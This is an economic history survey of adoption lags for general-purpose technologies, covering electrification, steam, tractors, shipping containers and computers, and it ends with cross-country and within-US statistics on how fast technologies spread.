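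David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. Few manufacturers were willing to write off a working steam engine and a building full of shafts. Devine notes that utilities sold power more easily to firms that were building new plants. High investment in the 1920s produced many new plants, which owners could design around individual motors from the start.

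Electric power was also expensive for a long time. By David's figures, its real annual price decline was only 1.3 percent between 1892 and 1902, then 6.8 percent over the next decade and 10 percent from 1912 to 1920. The price fell by nearly four fifths between 1902 and 1920. Steam turbines lowered the cost of generation, and utilities merged small local systems to keep large turbines in steady use.

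Power was such a small part of manufacturers' costs that savings on electricity alone can hardly have been decisive. The greater change was that a factory no longer needed its own power station. The share of manufacturers' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36 percent in 1909 to 57 percent in 1919. Small firms gained most, since many could not afford a generating plant and had been renting space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft.

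The evidence on the supply of engineers is more limited. To raise output with unit drive, a factory needed someone to choose the motors and plan the work around them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Sarah Sheridan, its head of sales, used engineers to sell the complete service. The company probably would not have offered this help for free if most of its customers had the necessary expertise, but one company's sales methods cannot show how many years a shortage of engineers added to the delay.

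Wages rose at about the same time as the factories changed. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted this flow, and new laws then ended it. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Workers changed jobs less often, and employers became more selective in hiring.

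Expensive labour gave firms a reason to reorganise, but it does not fully explain what happened. In the 1920s, output per hour and output per unit of capital tended to rise together in the same industries. If firms had merely replaced workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen. David and Wright argue that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. A stoppage did more damage in a fast-moving electrified plant, so reliable long-term employees became more valuable, and individual motors gave those employees more control over their own machines.

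### The same motors in Britain and Japan

If the technology alone had set the timing, other industrial countries should have followed a similar schedule. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) compares the United States with Britain and Japan.

| Country | Period | Manufacturing TFP growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1909–1919 | 0.2 |
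| | 1919–1929 | 5.3 |
| | 1929–1937 | Just under 2 |
| Japan | 1908–1920 | 2.2 |
| | 1920–1930 | 4.3 |
| | 1930–1938 | 2.2 |
| Britain | 1873–1913 | 0.6 |
| | 1924–1937 | 1.9 |

Britain developed large regional power networks later than the United States. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. British manufacturing productivity grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than in the previous five years, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Capital per unit of output fell in every group of manufacturing industries, much as it had in the United States.

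Britain's rapid catch-up suggests that the supply of power held back electrification there more than the cost of abandoning old plant did. British industry had plenty of steam-driven mills, so if that cost had been the main obstacle, electrification should have remained slow even after the grid arrived. British manufacturers could also copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out.

The British figures also weaken the wage explanation. Between 1913 and 1924, industrial wages rose by about 4.5 percent a year relative to wholesale prices in both countries. But TFP growth then accelerated by about five percentage points in American manufacturing and by little more than one in British manufacturing. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of adapting to high wages. American firms could also hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates, who could read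 instructions and learn new routines quickly.

Japan had less steam-powered industry to replace than the United States. Many small weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to power looms with electric motors, and by 1930 Japan had electrified its factories further than the United States had. Japanese productivity growth peaked in the 1920s, as American growth did, but rose more gently. David and Wright suspect that the First World War delayed the reorganisation of American factories and so made the later surge steeper. The Japanese peak does not appear in an older set of estimates, in which manufacturing productivity grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer the newer set, which adjusts for changes in working hours and in the use of capital.

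Electrification seems to have raised productivity in all three countries, but the timing depended on much besides the motor, including an act of Parliament in Britain and the small stock of steam engines in Japan.

### From one case to a general law

There are reasons to doubt that every general-purpose technology needs about forty years. One comes from the comparison with Britain and Japan. The long American lag included the time it took to invent unit drive, suitable machine tools and regional power networks, which countries that came later could adopt ready-made. Another is that not every earlier change of power source required so much rebuilding. According to Devine, when American manufacturers moved from water to steam before 1870, they kept the same shafts and belts and did not have to redesign their factories.

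The economist Jack Triplett objected in 1998 that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices, so one could learn little about computers from the timing of electrification. David replied that the gap narrowed when one compared similar stages of development and allowed for software that used up much of the added computing power. He also thought the speed of the change depended on how easily firms could alter everything connected with the new technology, from their equipment to their organisation, so prices were the wrong thing to concentrate on.

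David thought the history of the motor could show that, around 1990, it was too early to write off the computer, but not that a surge in productivity was bound to follow. He warned that close numerical parallels between two technologies were probably coincidence, and that the path of diffusion depended on private decisions and public policies that nobody could know in advance.

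## Case studies of steam, tractors, shipping containers and computers

American factories were slow to gain from electric motors, mainly because owners had to rebuild the factories and engineers had to work out new ways of using the motors. Other technologies spread slowly for different reasons. Early steam engines burned too much coal, and early tractors were too crude to replace horses while farm labour was cheap. Shipping containers made loading far cheaper from the first voyage, but their wide use depended on changes to ports, ships and box sizes. For decades, computers were a very small part of firms' equipment.

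### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but British industry got more of its power from water than from steam for another sixty years. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) traces the shift to steam using J. W. Kanefsky's horsepower estimates and the cost of running an engine in a Lancashire textile mill.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
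|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

The 1760 cost is for a Newcomen engine, the type that pumped water from mines before Watt's engine. In 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

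The main obstacle to the spread of steam power was the amount of coal the engines burned. A Newcomen engine needed about 30 pounds to produce one horsepower for an hour, and a Watt engine, which used low-pressure steam, needed 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth, but they required much stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines used them early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. They became profitable in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel.

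Crafts divides steam's contribution to growth in output per worker into two parts. The first comes from giving each worker more steam power. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, and income from steam engines was about 1.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. The second comes from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which is equivalent to 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. He applies the same method to railways, which at first ran entirely on steam.

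| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and its peak effect on the economy at about 80 years, or about a hundred years in the version he published in 2004. The two figures fit the beginning and end of the same peak period, 1850 to 1870.

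Railways supplied about two thirds of that peak. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 percent of GDP. Steam's largest contribution to growth therefore came from railways, which hardly existed for the first sixty years after Watt's patent and then spread quickly.

The estimates leave out any gains that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Later gains may have been larger, because better engines made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in cities and steamships made foreign trade cheaper. Counting them would raise the peak but not move it earlier.

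### Tractors

In 1910, horses on American farms were worth about 25 percent of a year's farm output, and tractors were worth 0.3 percent. By 1960, horses had fallen to 1 percent and tractors had risen to 13.5 percent. Manuelli and Seshadri give these figures in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, where they try to explain why the change took so long. Farmers still kept more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and tractor adoption sped up only after 1940.

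The delay in adopting tractors looks odd because, after inflation, a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. Different researchers have blamed a lack of credit, uncertain crop prices and the way southern landowners organised their tenant plantations.

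Manuelli and Seshadri built a model without these obstacles. Its farmers know everything about tractors, can rent one for as long as they need it, and each year choose the cheapest mix of machines, animals, workers and land. They still adopt tractors slowly, for two reasons.

One is that tractors improved. Using the prices and characteristics of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955, Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer who paid a 1920s price in the 1950s got a far more useful machine.

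The other reason is wages. Horses take more labour than tractors, so they are most attractive when labour is cheap. Suppose a job needs either a team of horses for $4 and four hours of work, or a tractor for $7 and one hour. At 75 cents an hour, the job costs $7 with horses and $7.75 with a tractor, so the farmer keeps the horses. If the wage doubles, the tractor becomes cheaper, at $8.50 against $10. Real farm wages did not rise between 1910 and about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

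Manuelli and Seshadri fed the actual prices, wages and interest rates into the model, and it closely reproduced the growth in the number of tractors, including the S-curve. It was less accurate for horses, which farmers gave up more slowly after 1940 than the model predicted. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model produced about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, it produced far too few in every decade.

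The model's fit is less impressive than it first appears, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted general farm productivity so that total output matched in every year. The real test is how well the model fits the years in between. They also used five-year averages of prices and wages, and concede that the averaging partly makes up for leaving out the cost of changing over. Their result shows that adoption can be slow without ignorance or irrational delay, though some farmers may still have lacked credit.

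The model also takes the improvement of tractors as given, so it does not explain why engineers needed decades to develop good ones. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross finds that early tractors could do only a few kinds of farm work. They spread rapidly where they were suitable, but reached other crops and tasks only after manufacturers had developed more general designs.

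Total factor productivity in farming rose by a factor of 2.3 between 1910 and 1960. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, causes unrelated to tractors account for a factor of 1.6. If tractors explain the rest, they raised farm productivity by a little over 40 percent in fifty years, or about 0.7 percent a year. This figure is rough because it combines a model's estimate with an official statistic. It also covers only farming. The number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million to 6 million over the same period, and the economy also gained whatever the departing workers produced in other jobs.

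### Shipping containers

The cargo ship *Warrior* carried 194,582 bags, barrels, crates and cartons from Brooklyn to Germany in 1954. Dockworkers moved each of them into a warehouse, onto the ship, off the ship and into another warehouse. The crossing took ten and a half days, but some of the cargo spent more than three months in transit. The historian Marc Levinson writes in *The Box That Shrank the World* that loading and unloading accounted for more than a third of the cost of the voyage.

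Railways and shipping lines began carrying cargo in large steel containers in the 1920s, but dockworkers had to climb a ladder to attach hooks to each one, then push it into place among loose crates. Most containers made a single trip because nobody at the destination had freight to send back in them.

Malcom McLean, who owned an American trucking company, wanted to move truck bodies by sea to avoid crowded highways. On 26 April 1956 a crane in Newark lifted 58 of them onto the *Ideal X*, a converted tanker, and five days later trucks collected them in Houston. His accountants put the cost of loading at 15.8 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 on an ordinary ship.

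Containers spread slowly despite a saving of 97 percent, because many people besides McLean had to change what they did. Containers needed suitable cranes, and the first one designed for them started work only in January 1959. Ports such as New York and London had narrow streets and old piers, and were reluctant to spend much on an unproven system. Shipping lines often had to go to small ports and install their own cranes. Dockworkers' unions from Australia to Venezuela went on strike to protect their members' jobs. Regulators insisted that freight rates depend on a container's contents, so a customer could pay more to ship cigarettes than furniture, even though cigarettes cost no more to move.

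The boxes also came in many sizes. Some companies used containers 17 feet long, others 28 or 35, and most of the 58,000 privately owned containers in the United States in 1959 were under 8 feet. A shipping line that invested in one size could not count on any other company's cranes, trucks or railway wagons to handle it.

Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, describe how this obstacle disappeared. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board set standard lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, and said it would subsidise only container ships built for them. The International Standards Organization adopted these lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller European ones, and agreed on rules for strength and lifting in 1965. By then, dockworkers' unions on both American coasts had also made agreements that allowed much lower labour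 costs.

Containers then spread very quickly. Over a few weeks in summer 1965, American and European shipowners announced 26 projects to convert ordinary ships to carry containers. Regular services across the Atlantic began in 1966, and Levinson reports that within three years container ships carried almost all the trade on the North Atlantic. Bernhofen and colleagues found that the share of suitable cargo travelling in containers rose in British trade from 20 percent in 1967 to about 80 percent in 1973, and in Japanese trade from 20 percent in 1970 to more than 80 percent in the late 1970s. The Vietnam War helped containers spread in Asia, because McLean's ships took military supplies to Vietnam and had empty containers to fill on the way home.

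Productivity on the docks rose just as sharply. A consultants' study of Britain and Europe found that a dockworker handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 in 1970–71. The journey time from Europe to Australia fell from 70 days to 34.

The effect on trade is harder to establish. Bernhofen and colleagues used data on 157 countries from 1962 to 1990 to compare trade between pairs of countries before and after both had started using containers. After fifteen years, containers were associated with a rise in trade of 1,240 percent among rich countries and about 900 percent among all countries. Both figures are implausible as estimates of the effect on total trade, because world trade grew only about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990. Trade was also already growing at different rates among early and later adopters before containers arrived. Bernhofen and colleagues therefore warn against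 crediting containers with all of the increase.

They also compared goods that fit in containers with goods that do not, such as assembled cars and heavy machinery, within pairs of countries that had both adopted containers. By this measure, containers added 17.4 percent to trade among rich countries and 14.1 percent worldwide, though the worldwide gain appeared only after ten to fifteen years. This comparison is more convincing because it largely removes other factors that helped two countries trade more. The estimates may be too low, since they miss any benefit of modern ports that all goods shared.

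Manufacturers took longer to adjust than shipping lines did. According to a summary of *The Box* by Danny Reviews, Levinson believes global manufacturing felt the container's full effects only in the mid-1980s, thirty years after the first voyage. By then the United States had loosened regulation of trucks, trains and shipping, which let customers negotiate lower rates, and companies had learned to buy parts from distant suppliers instead of making everything in one huge plant.

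### Computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This contrast became known as the Solow paradox. Productivity was growing slowly while computers spread. According to The New York Review of Books, about 40 percent of businesses had invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80 percent had by the 1990s. The share of American workers who used a computer rose from a quarter in 1987 to a half.

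One explanation for the Solow productivity paradox is that computers were still a small share of the economy. Triplett (1999) began with this explanation when he reviewed the common ones in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. The main evidence comes from Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*. Computers and related equipment made up only 2 percent of the value of American business equipment and buildings in 1993, and they calculated that this equipment had added just 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth between 1970 and 1992.

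The contribution of computers to economic growth is the growth rate of the computer stock multiplied by computers' share of national income. Computers earn more than 2 percent of the income from capital, because a computer has to earn a lot relative to its price to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value in a year to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling prices, so it had to bring in 68 percent of its price to give its owner the normal net return of 4 percent. Even so, computer hardware earned only 1.4 percent of business income in the early 1990s. With the stock growing by 17.5 percent a year, hardware added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth.

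In 1994 Oliner and Sichel doubted that computers would raise growth much during the rest of the decade, because they expected computers to remain a small share of capital. Growth in output per hour then rose from 1.61 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.66 percent in 1996–99. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) used almost the same method as the 1994 work to explain the increase.

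| Source of the increase | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More computers, software and communication equipment per hour worked | 0.46 |
| More efficient production of computers and their chips | 0.26 |
| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Changes in the skills of the workforce | −0.13 |
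| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 1.05 |

The first two sources account for about two thirds of the increase. Only the first measures the spread of computers through the economy. It grew because firms were adding hardware twice as fast as before, at 36 percent a year, and because hardware's share of income had risen to 1.8 percent. The second came from within the computer industry, which was making better machines at lower cost. Some of the 0.32 points in the rest of business may have come from firms that had learned to use computers well, but the method cannot separate this effect from others.

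Other economists reached different results. Robert Gordon at first argued that computer production explained the whole increase after removing the effect of the economic boom. With revised data, he estimated that the underlying trend had risen by 0.5 points, of which computer production explained about 0.3. Michael Kiley assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work, and estimated that computers had reduced growth by 0.27 points a year between 1985 and 1998. His reasoning resembles the productivity J-curve, in which firms' uncounted investment first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated the temporary costs, since even a mature computer system needs constant support.

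Growth accounting of this kind assumes that computers earn the same net return as any other capital. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) tested the returns directly in *Computing Productivity* by comparing changes in computer use with changes in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as a normal investment would, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much.

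Brynjolfsson and Hitt conclude that firms were also making large, slow investments in complements to computers, such as new forms of organisation. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), they used case studies and statistics to argue that such investments strongly affect what a computer is worth to a firm. Errors in company records may also explain part of the pattern, because they obscure a change over one year more than a change over seven, which makes the short-run effect look too small.

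The view that computers were too few to matter and the view that firms had to reorganise are partly compatible, because a few firms can gain a lot from a technology that is still too rare to affect national statistics. But if every firm had earned five times the normal contribution in the early 1990s, computer hardware would have added about 1.1 points a year to productivity growth, leaving only about half a point for everything else. Either the largest gains were unusual, or the official statistics missed part of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt favour the second explanation and argue that firms were benefiting well before the national figures improved.

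Computers took less time than steam to affect productivity. Crafts calculates that the use and production of information technology together added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. This is much more than Oliner and Sichel's 0.16 points because it also covers software, communication equipment and the efficiency of the industry itself. American statistics make a generous allowance for the improving quality of computers, which Crafts thinks accounts for up to 0.2 points of the gap with steam. Subtracting that still leaves at least 0.48 points, more than steam's peak of 0.38. He suggests the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers so soon.

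### How typical the four cases are

The lags in the table run between different kinds of events, so they are not a ranking of the four technologies by speed.

| Case | Main bottleneck | Length of the lag | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Engines that burned too much coal | About 80 years, from Watt's patent in 1769 to the start of steam's peak contribution in 1850 | High-pressure engines, better boilers and railways |
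| Tractors in the United States | Crude machines and cheap farm labour | About 30 years, from 1910 to faster adoption after 1940 | Better tractors and a doubling of farm wages |
| Shipping containers | Ports, ships, cranes, labour rules and box sizes that had to change together | 10 years from the first voyage to transatlantic service in 1966, and about 30 to the full effect on manufacturing | Standard sizes, union agreements and specially built equipment |
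| Computers in the United States | A small share of capital, and firms that had not yet reorganised | About 25 years, from 1971, Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date, to the rise in productivity growth after 1995 | Much faster investment in computers and networks, and probably reorganisation |

The four cases here are a selected sample and probably exaggerate how long a useful technology normally takes to spread. Historians study steam and containers because they eventually transformed whole industries, and all four cases had a conspicuous delay. Steam locomotives took 54 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their final level of use. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years. Another study, of 21 innovations, found an average of 15 years.

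Studying only successful technologies also gives too hopeful a picture of how delays end, because a technology that never spreads has no productivity lag to measure. Even the larger samples mostly contain innovations that did spread. Nuclear power, by contrast, supplied less than 4 percent of American electricity in 1971, 11 percent in 1980 and about 20 percent in 1990, which looks like the first half of an S-curve, but then its share stopped rising. This would have been hard to predict in the mid-1980s from adoption figures alone. Manuelli and Seshadri point to cheaper oil and the cost of storing radioactive waste as reasons.

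## Cross-country statistics on two centuries of adoption

Historians tend to write about technologies with memorable delays. To find the usual delay, economists have compiled statistics on technology use across countries. One dataset, CHAT, covers 104 technologies in more than 160 countries over 200 years. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lags varied widely and were shorter for newer technologies.

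The 45 years do not include a technology's later spread within each country.

### Inferring a starting date from a curve

For most countries, nobody recorded when a technology was first used. The statistics often begin later, and they measure telephones, tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours rather than the share of people who have adopted the technology. Comin and Hobijn therefore infer the starting date from the shape of the curve in the later data.

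In their model, a technology is a growing family of versions, such as successive designs of tractor. While a country has only a few versions, each new one adds a lot to what the technology can do there. Once it has many, another adds little. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then settles into a steady trend. In simplified form, the equation that Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, fit to the data is

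ln(use) = country's level + effect of income + trend × t + c × ln(t − T),

where t is the current year, T is the year in which adoption began, and c sets how strongly new versions raise use.

The last term adds c/(t − T) to the yearly growth rate, so the extra growth shrinks as time passes after adoption. If c is 1 and a country's telephone use is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than income and the trend would imply, adoption began ten years ago. If it is growing only 2 points faster, adoption began fifty years ago. The number of telephones does not affect the inferred date, because the country's level term absorbs it.

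Comin and Hobijn estimate the trend and c from American data, which they consider the most reliable, and assume both are the same everywhere. They then fit a starting date and level to each of the other countries. For steam and motor ships, the estimated starting dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags from the first American steamboat patent in 1788 are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The starting dates are based on growth in tonnage, so they may not match the arrival of a country's first steamship.

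The assumption that the curvature, c, is the same in every country is critical. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and tested this assumption by letting the curvature differ between countries. They could not reject a common value in 94 percent of cases. That is reassuring, although real differences are also hard to detect in noisy data.

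In the 2008 draft, the method dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented for almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology. Some of these countries had noisy data, or data only from long after adoption. In others, mostly in Africa, decolonisation or civil war had disrupted the curve. Comin and Hobijn kept the 65 percent of estimates that were plausible and precise, so the average lag leaves out some of the countries with the most troubled histories.

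### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Comin and Mestieri find an average lag of 42 years. Their estimates for individual technologies show how much that average conceals.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Quickest tenth of countries, at most | Slowest tenth of countries, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58 | 171 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | −1 | 91 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4 | 92 |
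| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

(The negative figure for the telegraph reflects estimation error.)

Adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Comin and Mestieri compare a group of Western countries (including Japan) with the rest of the world. By their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from about four decades to three or four years.

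Over the same period, Western and non-Western countries diverged in how intensively they used new technologies. Comin and Mestieri measure this intensity by the height of a country's adoption curve, after adjusting for its income and how late it adopted the technology. Non-Western countries used technologies invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did. For a technology invented in 1983, the fitted trend implies only about 24 percent.

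An early draft of the same paper (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) illustrates both changes with two pairs of countries. Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain in adopting steam and motor ships, while Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States in adopting personal computers. But relative to the size of their economies, Britain had about two and a half times as much shipping tonnage as Indonesia, and the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

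The evidence for the widening gap in use is weaker than that for the shrinking gap in arrival. Outside the West, a technology's date of invention explains 41 percent of the variation in adoption lags but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity of use. The widening could also arise because people buy disproportionately more technology as they grow richer. But when Comin and Mestieri allowed for this, relative intensity still fell by 0.44 percent for each year later a technology was invented, compared with 0.50 percent in their main estimate.

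### The effect on incomes

Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri used a model of economic growth to see how much of this divergence their estimated adoption lags and intensities could explain. In the simulation, the income ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters of the actual increase.

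Much of the harm from technologies arriving late came in the nineteenth century. In the simulation, growth took off around 1830 in Western countries but only around 1870 in the others, and differences in adoption lags produced half of the income divergence by 1900. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poor countries catch up, but their low intensity of use outweighed this benefit. If relative intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

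Comin and Mestieri did not adjust their adoption estimates to reproduce the growth of the income gap, which makes the match more impressive. Still, the simulation assumes that technology drives income in the way the model describes, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Bad roads, for example, reduce the use of trucks but also make a country poorer in other ways, and some of that loss may be wrongly attributed to the lower use of trucks. The result also weakens when demand for technology is allowed to rise faster than income, which cut the share of the divergence explained from 80 to 67 percent in the 2013 draft.

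Bringing in a technology early may do little for a poor country's growth if few people and firms later use it heavily.

### Mobile networks, solar power and electric cars

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) paper, extends these estimates to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, close to the earlier figures, partly because most of the technologies are the same. The six additions differ greatly from one another.

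| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | Large turbine in Denmark, 1978 | 23 |
| 2G mobile network | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 |
| 3G mobile network | Public service in Japan, 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile network | Commercial service in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

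Part of the contrast comes from the choice of starting event. The measured period for solar power and electric cars starts with a laboratory cell and a prototype, decades before either sold widely, while the period for mobile networks starts with a commercial service, after engineers had finished most of the development.

Fink and colleagues also find that the gap in intensity has begun to close. Developing countries use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones on average, but the figure is 110 percent for 2G and 135 percent for 4G. The mobile figures, however, are based on how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not their household owns a phone. The finding of convergence after 1990 rests entirely on the three mobile networks, so it is good evidence that operators built masts in poor countries but weak evidence about how much people there used the networks.

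The estimates for mobile networks are also uncertain. Only 98 of the 251 national series, including 23 of the 110 for 2G, passed the tests for plausibility and precision. The paper's abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the only two such technologies in the sample, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years.

### Which technologies spread fastest once they arrive

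Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, study how technologies spread within countries after they arrive. Their dataset, HATCH, contains 5,990 national series on 130 technologies. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and kept fewer than a third, mainly those the curve fitted very closely. In the median case, use took 27.5 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its final level.

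Converting their median speeds into years with the formula ln(81)/b gives the following differences.

| Kind of technology | Median years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Digital | 17 |
| Infrastructure | 55 |
| Simple | 23 |
| Complex | 37 |
| Standardised | 23 |
| Customised for each user | 40 |
| Does not replace an existing technology | 20 |
| Replaces an existing technology | 34 |

Technologies also spread faster if they were small, cheap and short-lived, or used little material for their price. Replacements for existing technologies spread slowly, although Greene and colleagues had expected them to spread quickly because a market already existed for them. This could be because owners keep old equipment until it wears out, but the study does not test that explanation.

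Individuals took a median of 20 years to adopt technologies, while firms took 27. Much of this difference seems to be because individuals buy smaller things than firms do. Among technologies of similar size and price, firms were faster. The rapid spread of phones among consumers is therefore a poor guide to how quickly firms will install a new production line.

How fast a technology spread depended less on the country than on the technology. Technologies spread faster in countries with more capable governments, but this explained only 2 percent of the variation in speed. Neither research spending nor public attitudes to technology had a significant relationship with speed. No combination of traits explained more than 32 percent of the variation. Forecasts of a new technology's spread based on its general characteristics are therefore likely to have large errors.

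### Fifty years to cross one country

National averages can hide slow diffusion between regions. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) measured this diffusion within the United States by searching text for the names of new technologies. They collected two-word phrases, such as "cloud computing", that appeared in influential patents but not in ordinary English before 1970. They used Wikipedia to filter out phrases that did not describe technologies, which left 1,286 technologies. They then searched job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million advertisements that mentioned at least one of these technologies.

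The study measures a technology's age from the year its patents first took off, which was 1994 for machine learning. A technology's jobs are highly concentrated geographically at first. Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington account for 56 percent of the places that pioneered the technologies executives and investors discuss most. Geographic concentration falls by 18.5 percent in the first decade. At the estimated rates, the jobs would take 54 years to spread evenly across the country if the calculation follows each technology over time, or 82 years if it also compares older technologies with newer ones. Kalyani and colleagues (2025) give a figure of around 50 years in the published version.

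An even spread is a demanding standard, since it requires every town to have its proportional share of jobs in every technology. The figure is also extrapolated from estimates that cover only the first thirty years of a technology's life. Changes in how employers write job advertisements could account for some of the apparent slowness or speed, since employers stop mentioning a technology once everyone takes it for granted.

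When a technology emerges, 57 percent of its jobs are in occupations that typically require a degree, and this share falls by only 0.23 percentage points a year. The geographic concentration of low-skilled jobs falls about 40 percent faster than that of high-skilled jobs. Most of the low-skilled jobs involve using the technology, while research, development and production stay near the places that pioneered it. Those places would keep some advantage in high-skilled jobs for about 45 years. Kalyani and colleagues find signs that less-educated workers join in because the technology becomes standardised and easier to use, while training seems to play little part.

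These recent technologies, many of them digital, spread slowly even within one rich country with a common language and no internal tariffs, which suggests that distance still matters.

### Whether diffusion keeps speeding up

CHAT and HATCH both show newer technologies spreading faster, even though one measures when a technology arrives in a country and the other measures how quickly its use grows afterwards. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags had been falling throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before the internet. The most likely explanation is that adoption really has sped up, but there are several reasons to doubt that the change is as large as it looks or will continue.

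Much of the fall in adoption lags came from slow countries catching up. The quickest tenth of countries had the telephone within 4 years of its invention and cars within 6, but took up to 11 years to adopt personal computers and mobile phones. Among the slowest tenth, the lag fell from at least 92 years for the telephone to at least 19 for the mobile phone. By the 1980s little of the gap between countries remained, so further catching up could not shorten lags much more.

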